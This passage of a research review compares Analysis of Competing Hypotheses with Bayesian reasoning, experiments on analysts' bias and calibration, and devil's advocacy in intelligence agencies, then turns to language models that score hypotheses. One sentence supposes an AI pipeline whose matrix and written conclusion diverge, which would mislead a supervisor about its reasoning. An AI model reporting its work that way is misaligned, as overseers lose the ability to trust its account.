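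| Newspaper report no longer counted twice | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Vibration alarms included | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| Past frequency of each cause included | 95% | 3% | 2% |

An item can score at most two points, however strongly it contradicts a hypothesis. The missing outside connection makes a cyberattack ten times less probable relative to the other explanations, while the political dispute only halves the relative probability of a fault or sabotage. Yet two items as weak as the dispute would offset the missing connection in the scores. Analysts also differ in when they double a mark. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A and that three items contradict hypothesis B more strongly. A scores 5 from each of them. B scores 6 from the analyst who doubles all three marks, 5 from the one who doubles two and 3 from the one who doubles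 none. The three analysts therefore rank the hypotheses in three different ways.

Dependence between pieces of evidence is also a problem in practice. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) gave ACH users two clues that always agreed, so the second added no information. The users still tended to score both in full, and this tendency grew stronger when the experimenters made the redundancy more obvious.

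ACH gives no points for a consistent or neutral mark, so the vibration alarms have no effect on the scores, even though they are four times as probable under a fault as under either rival. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strong contradiction loses to a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction.

The matrix has no place for prior odds. An analyst could enter the record of past shutdowns as a sixth item of evidence, but it would count for one or two points like any other row.

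ACH and Bayesian calculation sometimes agree. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, work through a case in which a graffiti suspect is either a gang member or a street artist. A background check and a doubtful informant point to a street artist, while a completely reliable informant points to a gang. After adjusting for each source's reliability, ACH gives the gang hypothesis 2.5 points of inconsistency and the street artist hypothesis 4, so the gang hypothesis ranks first. A Bayesian calculation with plausible numbers gives the gang hypothesis a probability of 84%. Counting contradictions works reasonably well when the sources are independent, the ratings follow the real strength of the evidence and neither hypothesis is much more likely at the outset.

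### Experiments on confirmation bias

Few experimenters measured bias, coherence, accuracy and confidence together. Coherence here means obeying the rules of probability, such as by giving rival hypotheses probabilities that add up to 100%. The table compares the results of people who used ACH with those of people who did not. A dash marks an outcome that was not a main comparison.

| Participants | Bias | Coherence | Accuracy | Confidence |
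|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 staff of a US research company | Lower, but only among novices | – | – | No clear change |
| 50 UK analysts | Mixed | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower | Somewhat higher |
| 46 UK intelligence staff, university staff and students | No clear change | – | – | – |
| 191 law students | No clear change | – | – | No clear change |
| 147 Canadians | – | Lower | No clear change | – |
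| 227 Canadian graduates | – | No gain | – | Too cautious with or without ACH |

The first row is the experiment that people usually cite as Lehner and colleagues (2008), which first appeared as a technical report, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). The 24 volunteers weighed three explanations for the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, which has never been conclusively explained. The explanations were a crewman who rammed the powder bags too hard, a spark from friction, and a gun captain intent on killing himself. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half received an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others read without a matrix and rated the evidence only at the end.

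Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a hypothesis and their rating of the next round's evidence for it. An unbiased reader's correlation should be close to zero. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Twelve of the volunteers happened to have worked as intelligence analysts. Among them, the correlation was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference also well within chance. Among the novices, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. ACH seems to have helped the novices, who were more biased than the analysts without it.

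That result comes from seven novices who used ACH and five who did not. The significance test also treated nine correlations per person as independent, though the points each person gave in a round had to add up to 100, so the novices' result is less secure than its tiny p-value suggests. Rating evidence as one reads it might also explain the result, since this could reduce bias even without a matrix of rival hypotheses. Cheikes and colleagues found no effect of delaying the ratings, but they looked only among the experienced analysts, for whom ACH had made no difference.

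Participants showed the bias by giving less weight to evidence they recognised as contradictory. They almost never read such evidence as support. ACH did not significantly weaken their attachment to a first guess either. The hypothesis a participant favoured after the first round averaged 47 points with ACH and 51 without.

In an earlier test by the Air Force sergeant Robert Folker, ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to the other. Cheikes and colleagues, who modelled their tutorial on Folker's, describe the result as mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) overstates it by crediting the test with showing a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches.

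Some experiments from the same period lacked the comparison groups needed to settle the question. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias in groups whose members started with different views. But all nine of its three-person student groups used ACH, so the result bears on whom to put in a group and can't show whether ACH helped. Kretz and colleagues had 27 junior engineers use ACH or one of two other techniques, neither mainly for testing hypotheses. ACH had no consistent advantage in the number of hypotheses people produced or in how often the evidence supported their choice.

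The later experiments had proper control groups and found no reduction in bias. Karvetski and Mandel cite Whitesmith (2019), who tested ACH in the form the UK Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The sample included seven UK intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024). An experiment of that size has less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

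Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case file that pointed to a suspect's guilt and let them choose further questions. One group was trained in ACH, while the control group only read about cognitive biases. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt afterwards, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix.

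The layout of the matrix may itself hinder analysts. In a further experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university faced a problem designed so that people who relied only on supporting evidence would pick one answer and people who also weighed contradictions would pick the other. Most of those who saw an ACH matrix or plain text picked the answer based on supporting evidence alone. Most of those who saw the same matrix turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, picked the other. In a companion test, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems. Most participants did not show the bias that ACH is meant to cure: two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contradictory evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. When the credibility of the evidence changed enough to reverse the answer, 98% of those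 who used both kinds of evidence changed their minds, compared with a third of the nine who used only contradictions.

### Fifty analysts and two papers

Two papers report the strongest test of accuracy, which took place at a UK intelligence organisation. Dhami and colleagues coded the analysts' written workings, while Mandel and colleagues analysed the questionnaire that the same 50 analysts filled in afterwards. A footnote in the 2019 paper confirms the overlap. Counting the papers as two independent results against ACH would be the same mistake as counting two verdicts from one critic as two checks.

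Trainers asked analysts who had already signed up for a course to take part. The analysts had been in the job for an average of 14 months. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training before the experiment and had to use the method. The rest were trained afterwards and could work as they liked. Everyone received the same puzzle about a captured man from a region with four fictitious tribes, the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). A briefing gave the share of each tribe with each of 12 features, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and said which features the man had. Assuming for simplicity that the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives an 8% chance that he is Acanda, 15% Bango, 46% Conda and 31% Dengo.

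Nine of the 25 ACH users named the Conda as most likely, and so did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Picking at random would have produced about six in each group. The groups also ordered the four tribes about equally well. The correlation between an analyst's ordering and the correct one averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without.

The probabilities themselves were less accurate with ACH. Mandel and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the Bayesian probability. It was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, and random numbers would have given 0.33. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it, so the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment does not prove that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this kind of problem implausible.

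Most of the extra error came from overstated confidence. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. ACH users therefore gave each tribe 44% on average, when the average should have been 25%. This difference between the groups could also be due to chance. But once Mandel and colleagues adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up to 100%, the gap in accuracy nearly disappeared. ACH users could tell the tribes apart about as well as the control group but were somewhat more confident in all of them, much like the booster in the first section's table.

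ACH users were much better than the control group at judging which evidence was useful. After the puzzle, everyone rated how useful each feature had been for identifying the tribe. ACH users' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. People do seem to learn which evidence matters by rating each item against every hypothesis. In the control group, analysts who judged usefulness well also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this is because ACH's scoring rule reduces every item to zero, one or two points before combining them. They had not predicted this difference between the groups, and it needs to be replicated.

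The analysts' workings help to explain the low accuracy. Only three of the 25 ACH users used the tribes' shares of the population at all, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Ignoring those shares means treating the tribes as equally large, in which case the same 12 features would make the Acanda the most likely tribe at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%. The Acanda's true probability is 8%, because they are so few.

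Training in ACH did not make the work more consistent either. Among participants whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could check, one of 25 ACH users applied the ratings consistently, compared with four of nine in the control group. The results on bias were mixed. ACH users were more likely to consider how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the hypotheses, but no more likely to consider all four hypotheses. When asked for future signs that would bear on their conclusion, they listed 22 that would support it and 19 that would count against it.

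### Coherentization and averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tested two ways of improving the probabilities after the analysts had finished. The first, coherentization, replaces a set of probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rules. If an analyst gives four rival hypotheses probabilities *y*₁ to *y*₄, the adjusted values *c*₁ to *c*₄ are those that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}(y_i-c_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_i=1,\;\;c_i\ge 0$$

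In practice this spreads the excess evenly. Probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add to 120%, so each loses 5 points and they become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across the 50 analysts, the adjustment cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total did slightly better, at 0.13.

The second method is averaging. The average of all 50 adjusted judgements had an error of 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Averaging only two or three analysts achieved most of the gain. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help.

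These gains look less impressive beside answers that need no analyst. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.13, lower than the typical analyst's after coherentization. Copying the tribes' population shares from the briefing would have produced an error of about 0.10, nearly as low as that of 50 analysts' averaged judgements. Mandel and colleagues also report that averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much as averaging the analysts' judgements reduced theirs, because both averages move towards the middle.

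Averaging did improve the order of the probabilities, which coherentization could not. Coherentization takes the same amount off every probability, so their order stays the same except where some reach zero and tie. Like the Platt scaling in the previous section, it corrects the level of confidence without improving discrimination. As the group of analysts grew, the order of the averaged probabilities came steadily closer to the correct one, while averaging random numbers produced no such improvement. Each analyst evidently had a little information about which tribes were more likely, and averaging cancelled out most of the noise.

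ACH may even reduce this gain. In the experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, participants judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their averaged judgements were more accurate before using ACH than after, and the difference grew as more people's judgements were averaged.

### Uncertain evidence

Karvetski and Mandel designed their experiment to use evidence closer to what intelligence analysts receive, instead of exact percentages and a prisoner given truth serum. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases like the graffiti suspect. Each case had a background check describing one hypothesis as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with the letter and number grades that NATO uses for a source's reliability and a report's credibility. Before seeing any case, the participants gave the probability they attached to each of these terms. The ACH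 group then followed a version of the procedure that scored each mark automatically and was modelled on widely used software.

Since the cases had no true answer, Karvetski and Mandel could test only coherence, which they did in five ways. Participants should have chosen the hypothesis they had just rated more probable, but they did so only 74% of the time, with or without ACH. The six cases formed three pairs that differed only in which way the evidence pointed, so the probabilities within each pair should have been mirror images. ACH users missed by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In both groups, the combined probability of the two hypotheses exceeded 100% by 13 to 21 points, and the excess was larger when the evidence was stronger overall.

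The fourth test compared each person's answers with what Bayes' rule gives for that person's own reading of the terms. The two favored the same hypothesis about two-thirds of the time, and ACH again made no difference. The Bayesian probabilities were on average 33 points from an even split, while the participants' own, after adjustment to add up to 100%, were only 13 points from it. People were too cautious about evidence they themselves considered strong, whereas analysts on the tribes problem had overstated nearly everything, and ACH corrected neither error.

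The last test used only the ACH matrices. A report from an informant who is right half the time should not favour either hypothesis. ACH users still scored such reports in favour of whichever hypothesis the informant had named, and these reports had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable one. We don't know whether people without a matrix would do the same, because only the ACH group gave these ratings.

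None of these studies seems to measure calibration in the strict sense, because the 50 analysts solved only one problem each and the Iowa and graffiti cases had no known answer.

### Replies from ACH's defenders

One reply is that the experiments tested careless use of ACH, and the 50 analysts' workings partly support this. Only five of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by contradictory evidence alone, as the fifth step requires, while 19 also added up supporting evidence. In an earlier study by Trent and colleagues, Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. An experiment on analysts with half a day's training is still a fair test of the policy of training them, but it is a weaker test of the method as Heuer wrote it. The five who followed the fifth step are too few to compare with the rest.

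The briefing allows a rough check of the method. Suppose an analyst follows the rules exactly, marking a feature as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half its members match the prisoner, and as very inconsistent if a tenth or fewer do. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie at 7 points, and the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, come last with 9. If the analyst then uses the fourth step to delete the two features that count against all four tribes, the Conda win with 3 points to 5 for each of the others. Following the rules exactly can therefore produce a three-way tie or the right answer, depending on a deletion that ACH leaves to the analyst's judgement. Ties were common among the ACH users, 20 of whom, out of 25, had at least one in their ranking, compared with three of the 16 others who ranked all the tribes.

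Defenders also say that laboratory problems are too well defined. The experimenter supplies the hypotheses and guarantees that one of them is true, whereas a real analyst may never think of the right one, and ACH begins by making people list alternatives. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on an unclear one, though this is an argument rather than a finding. ACH did no better with the vague and doubtful evidence in the graffiti cases, which answers part of the objection. Apart from the study of 27 engineers, which compared ACH with other techniques, there is little evidence on whether it helps people think of hypotheses.

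Another possibility, raised by a commenter on Hypothesis, is that Heuer's ideas have spread so widely that analysts without formal training already apply them. This has some support, since 14 of the 25 UK analysts in the control group drew a matrix with hypotheses across the top without being told to. If so, the control groups were partly using ACH, which would weaken the case against Heuer's ideas but not the case against spending training time on the full procedure.

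Some supporters point out that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to give probabilities. In the tribes data, however, rankings were no better with ACH than without it.

The defence of ACH that depends least on accuracy is its audit trail. Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions partly because the matrix records what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, however, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. In the control group, the conclusion matched the earlier workings in all 16 cases where a comparison was possible. A supervisor reading those nine matrices would have learned which evidence the analysts had looked at, but would have been misled about why they preferred one tribe. The same could happen with an AI pipeline that fills in a matrix and then writes its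 conclusion separately. The experiments do not show whether a supervisor catches more mistakes with a matrix than with an ordinary report. If so, ACH could be worth using even though it does not make the analyst more accurate.

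## Devil's advocacy and authentic dissent in human groups

ACH relies on analysts to look for contrary evidence in their own work. Devil's advocacy assigns the job to someone else, whatever that person believes. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped it in its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes this as a switch to authentic dissent, in which the dissenter holds the opposing view. Her experiments suggest that assigned and authentic dissent have different effects even when the arguments are the same.

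### How intelligence services assign a critic

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Two days earlier, a US intelligence report had called major hostilities unlikely. Officials in Israel and the United States concluded that their analysts needed a designated critic.

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the American plan. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. In February 1975 his deputy Samuel Wilson proposed appointing a senior officer as devil's advocate on selected papers. A paper would normally qualify only if it was unusually significant for US interests, contained clearly controversial judgements, or made estimates that would do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would stay with the paper from start to finish and gather the views of other dissenters.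 Where a mistake could be very damaging, the advocate and the officer responsible for the paper would also send a written report to the director or the board that oversaw such papers.

Officials disagreed about how much the advocate should know. Richard Shryock, who had led the reviews of several past failures, wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. Shryock thought the challenge would be valuable more for its different perspective than for its expertise. Wilson's senior officer would have had more expertise but might also have absorbed the consensus.

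They also disagreed about what to do with the objections. General Daniel Graham, Wilson's predecessor, suggested printing them in an annex labelled as an artificial position. Shryock thought they should be used to correct the analysts, not to give policymakers a rival view. One official asked what policymakers should do with a contrary assessment that the analysts had no reason to accept. Others complained that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows the role is an act. The staff study that collected these opinions noted that managers preferred the options least likely to have a real impact. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on Wilson's proposal.

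Israel created a permanent devil's advocate unit inside its Military Intelligence Directorate, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and that their memos went directly to the head of the directorate and to all major decision-makers.

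*Intelligence Supervision*, a January 2024 review from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, discusses a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They describe devil's advocacy as one of four approaches, alongside peer review, alternative thinking and a "shadow" approach. The critics do not always know everything the analysts have said and done, and there is now more material than a small staff can read. They can also struggle to identify a claim to attack, because analysts often write vaguely or mix several arguments together.

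An official critic needs the goodwill of the people it challenges. Confrontation strains relations with the analysts and can get the critics excluded from the discussions where assessments take shape, so Sternberg and his co-authors recommend combining it with dialogue. They also report that the unit works better when the intelligence chief trusts its head.

### What is known about the Israeli unit's effect

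During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli warship and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate unit had pointed to reports that Hezbollah did have them. Leiden counts this among the cases where the unit made an impact, but it is better evidence that the unit was right than that anyone acted on its advice.

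Something similar seems to have happened before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head had challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times in the preceding three weeks. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated his argument the next day at a weekly debate before the intelligence chief. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He said the notes reached all the senior decision-makers, but his account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. As he described it, his argument gave no date or method of attack.

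We can't tell from these cases how much weight a warning from the unit deserves. A critic whose job is to oppose the consensus tends to predict trouble whenever the consensus expects quiet, and some of those predictions will come true. To estimate the likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how often the unit warned of things that never happened. Sternberg and his co-authors judge the unit by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, not by whether its assessments proved right. A unit could meet that standard while usually being wrong.

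Other assessments are harsher. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues that Israeli intelligence had no effective way of questioning its assumptions, even though the unit existed. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), thinks conformity was worse in 2023 than in 1973. He says that in 1973 many people in military intelligence warned of the danger and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Having an official critic for fifty years evidently did not prevent a consensus, though a single country's history cannot show whether that consensus would have been even stronger without the unit.

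### Experiments with assigned critics

In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to analyse a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up recommendations and the other half attacked them, and they repeated this until both halves could accept the result. Dialectical inquiry groups also split in two, but the opposing half had to propose a rival plan built on contrary assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed. Both the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and the dialectical inquiry groups produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

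*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again made better decisions than consensus groups, but this time neither method outperformed the other. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the final decision less. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions, took less time and reacted more favourably. Some of the friction that worried intelligence officials may therefore fade as people get used to the procedure.

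It is unclear which kind of conflict works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared 25 groups on a planning task and reversed the 1986 result, finding that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found devil's advocacy more effective than following an expert's recommendation without challenge, but did not find the same general advantage for dialectical inquiry. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students, while the field groups were practising managers and had a leader, so the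 difference could come from the people or the setting as much as from the method.

The measured benefit of devil's advocacy also depends on what it is compared with. A participant who receives an expert's plan and a critique of it has read more than one who receives only the plan. Devil's advocacy could do better than the plan alone simply because the critique contains useful points, in which case a written list of weaknesses might do just as well. The comparison with consensus groups is fairer because everyone starts from the same case.

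### Assigned advocates and sincere dissenters

Nemeth's experiments kept the arguments fixed and changed only the reason for making them. In the earlier experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. Each thought she was reading the others' messages, but the experimenters had written them all. The group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. A pretest had shown that people pick a low figure in this case, and every participant started below $150,000.

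Two of the three supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as her own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were word for word the same in both dissenting roles. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated original thoughts from paraphrases, and noted whether they favoured the participant's position or considered both sides.

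People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and they weighed both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did. Nemeth concludes that the people who faced the devil's advocate were convincing themselves they had been right all along.

This is the main evidence that role-played opposition can strengthen the original view, but it supports a narrower claim. The difference Nemeth reports is between role-played and sincere dissent, so it does not show that an advocate leaves people more one-sided than no opposition would. A list of supporting thoughts also does not measure confidence, since a participant might write down five reasons for a low award and still be less sure of it than before.

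In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew she meant what she said. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

| What the group knew about the dissenter's own view | Had the experimenter assigned her the role? | Participants' solutions |
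|---|---|---|
| She believed what she argued | No | More numerous and more creative |
| She believed what she argued | Yes | No gain |
| She believed the opposite | Yes | No gain |
| Nothing | Yes | No gain |

The first two rows differ only in whether the dissenter was assigned to play devil's advocate. In both, she held the same opinion, the group knew it, and she typed the same words, yet the assignment removed the benefit. Nemeth says almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter.

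The outcome measured here was the number and quality of ideas. This matters to a research group looking for explanations it has overlooked, but a group can produce more ideas and still settle on a wrong one. A scripted dissenter also cannot answer new points, while a real advocate or an AI critic can follow an argument and press it. Nemeth's results show that a fixed set of objections has less effect when the dissenter has been assigned to make them. They are weaker evidence about an advocate who finds better objections because that is her job.

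In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested how devil's advocacy and real disagreement affected the evidence groups chose. They studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone already favoured the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Half of the groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how far groups sought information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence helped explain the result, since groups without real disagreement were surer of their choice and looked for more support for it.

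Real disagreement also improves accuracy on problems with a known answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose between four job candidates. A hidden profile divides the facts so that no member can identify the best candidate alone. Suppose everyone knows four strengths of candidate B, while candidate A has six strengths and each member knows a different two of them. Each member sees B ahead four to two, but if they pooled their facts they would see A ahead six to four. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that disagreed found the right candidate more often, even when every member was wrong at the start.

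Sincere dissent isn't always useful, though. In 1976 the CIA let outside "B Teams" compete with its own analysts on three Soviet questions. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively, according to Marchio. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic that soon leaked to the public, and people now remember the exercise as a case of politicised intelligence. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) argue in *Better Than Individuals?* that authentic dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is wrong or unpopular. The case of Pipes's team suggests a limit to this, at least when dissenters set out to discredit the people whose thinking they are supposed to stimulate.

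### Considering the opposite

A group can make better decisions without becoming better calibrated. Suppose it makes ten decisions, gets six right and is 80% confident in each. With a devil's advocate, it gets seven right and is 90% confident in each. Its decisions have improved, but its confidence still exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers cannot detect this gap from ratings of business plans, lists of thoughts or counts of solutions.

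Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff measured calibration directly in a 1980 study of individuals. They asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had people state the probability that their choice was right. In one experiment, participants who first listed reasons for and against each answer gave probabilities that matched their accuracy much better. In another, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason contradicting it, or both. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration. Writing only a supporting reason did not, apparently because people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

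This is the most direct human evidence that looking for objections improves calibration. But people were overconfident on these questions, so lowering every confidence rating by the same amount would also have improved calibration.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston applied the idea to how people evaluate evidence. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder, with results on both sides. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them and become more convinced of their original view. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this. They were less biased when told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. In a further experiment, participants chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality,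 and considering the opposite again corrected more bias than an appeal to fairness. These results suggest that a specific question helps more than a general warning, and the same may be true of the instructions developers give a disconfirming agent.

A related method uses the objection to produce a new estimate. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to date historical events, consider why their first answer might be wrong, and then answer again. According to the website Changing Minds, the average of the two answers was 4.1% more accurate than the first answer alone, compared with a gain of 0.3% for people who just guessed twice. Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true date. If an event took place in 1800 and someone guesses 1760 and then 1820, the average is 1790, and the error falls from 40 years to 10. If the second guess is 1770, the average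 is still 35 years out. Considering the opposite seems to make the second error less like the first, and a repeated check needs that difference to add information.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a much more demanding version, in which people spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close as anyone can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. The laboratory results above come from far less demanding exercises, some requiring only a single written reason, so they neither confirm nor contradict her.

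### Why objections might help or reassure

A critic may help by bringing new information, but that cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her sincere and assigned dissenters used the same script. Nor does it fully explain the hidden-profile results. Some earlier hidden-profile experiments had given the dissenter all the facts, so they could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of knowledge. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues avoided this problem by including groups in which everyone disagreed but nobody favoured the right candidate.

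The more likely explanation for those groups is that disagreement makes people look for facts they would otherwise have left out. The 2002 experiment showed this change directly in the information that groups requested. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found a compatible result in the business groups. A group's recommendations were better than the average of what its members had produced alone when it used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, but not when it used consensus.

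Assigned dissent may achieve less because people discount it. Doubts about the advocate's sincerity probably don't explain this, since the advocate who was known to believe her own case did no better than the others. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone playing a role because they have no hope of changing that person's mind, and that an assigned role shows none of the courage of open disagreement. Her experiments show that assignment matters, but not which of these reasons is correct.

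Reassurance would be more worrying, since people who have heard and answered an objection may feel that their view has passed a test. The extra supporting thoughts in Nemeth's first experiment fit this idea, but they would also fit people who dismissed the advocate and kept thinking as before. The 1989 study suggests the opposite, because managers who had gone through devil's advocacy accepted their group's decision less than those who had reached consensus, though they may have resented the process without doubting the decision. To separate reassurance from the other mechanisms, an experiment would have to tell some groups only that an advocate had attacked their plan, and show others the objections without saying where they came from. If the announcement alone raised confidence, neither new information nor a wider search could be the cause.

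### Evidence from intelligence work itself

Most of this research used students or business managers, and intelligence services have rarely tested devil's advocacy on their own analysts. Marchio reports that in 1982 a CIA review panel called the agency's record with the technique mixed and proposed trying it on one or two subjects. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 structured techniques had to draw largely on research from other fields. Coulthart concluded from that research that conflict between views broadens the information people consider. This agrees with the experiments on real dissent, but it does not show how well an official advocate inside an agency can produce the same effect.

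Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in 2018 that nobody knew how much structured techniques were improving intelligence analysis. Their objection applies especially to devil's advocacy, because a technique designed to reduce overconfidence can push people into underconfidence, and agencies that do not score their forecasts cannot tell when this happens. This is a real danger because some analysts are already too cautious. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found good calibration overall, with errors mainly toward too little confidence.

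## Language models that score rival hypotheses

Only five of the 25 analysts who used ACH in the UK experiment ranked the hypotheses the way the method prescribes. A program can enforce every step, fill in hundreds of cells that few people would have the patience for, and use a better scoring rule than Heuer's count of contradictions.

### ACH as an algorithm

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, describe a system called EMR-ACH that answers forecasting questions by choosing from a fixed list of hypotheses. The language model first writes a set of indicators, which are observable signs that would separate one hypothesis from another. It writes eight of them when there are two hypotheses. It then rates how each indicator *j* bears on each hypothesis *k*, from "strongly disconfirms" to "strongly implies", and the program converts the rating to a number *I*ⱼₖ between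 −1 and 1. Next, the model reads ten news articles and gives each article *i* a number *A*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it shows indicator *j*. The score of a hypothesis is

$$\text{Score}(h_k)=\sum_i\sum_j d_j\,A_{ij}\,I_{jk},\qquad d_j=\text{Var}_k(I_{jk})$$

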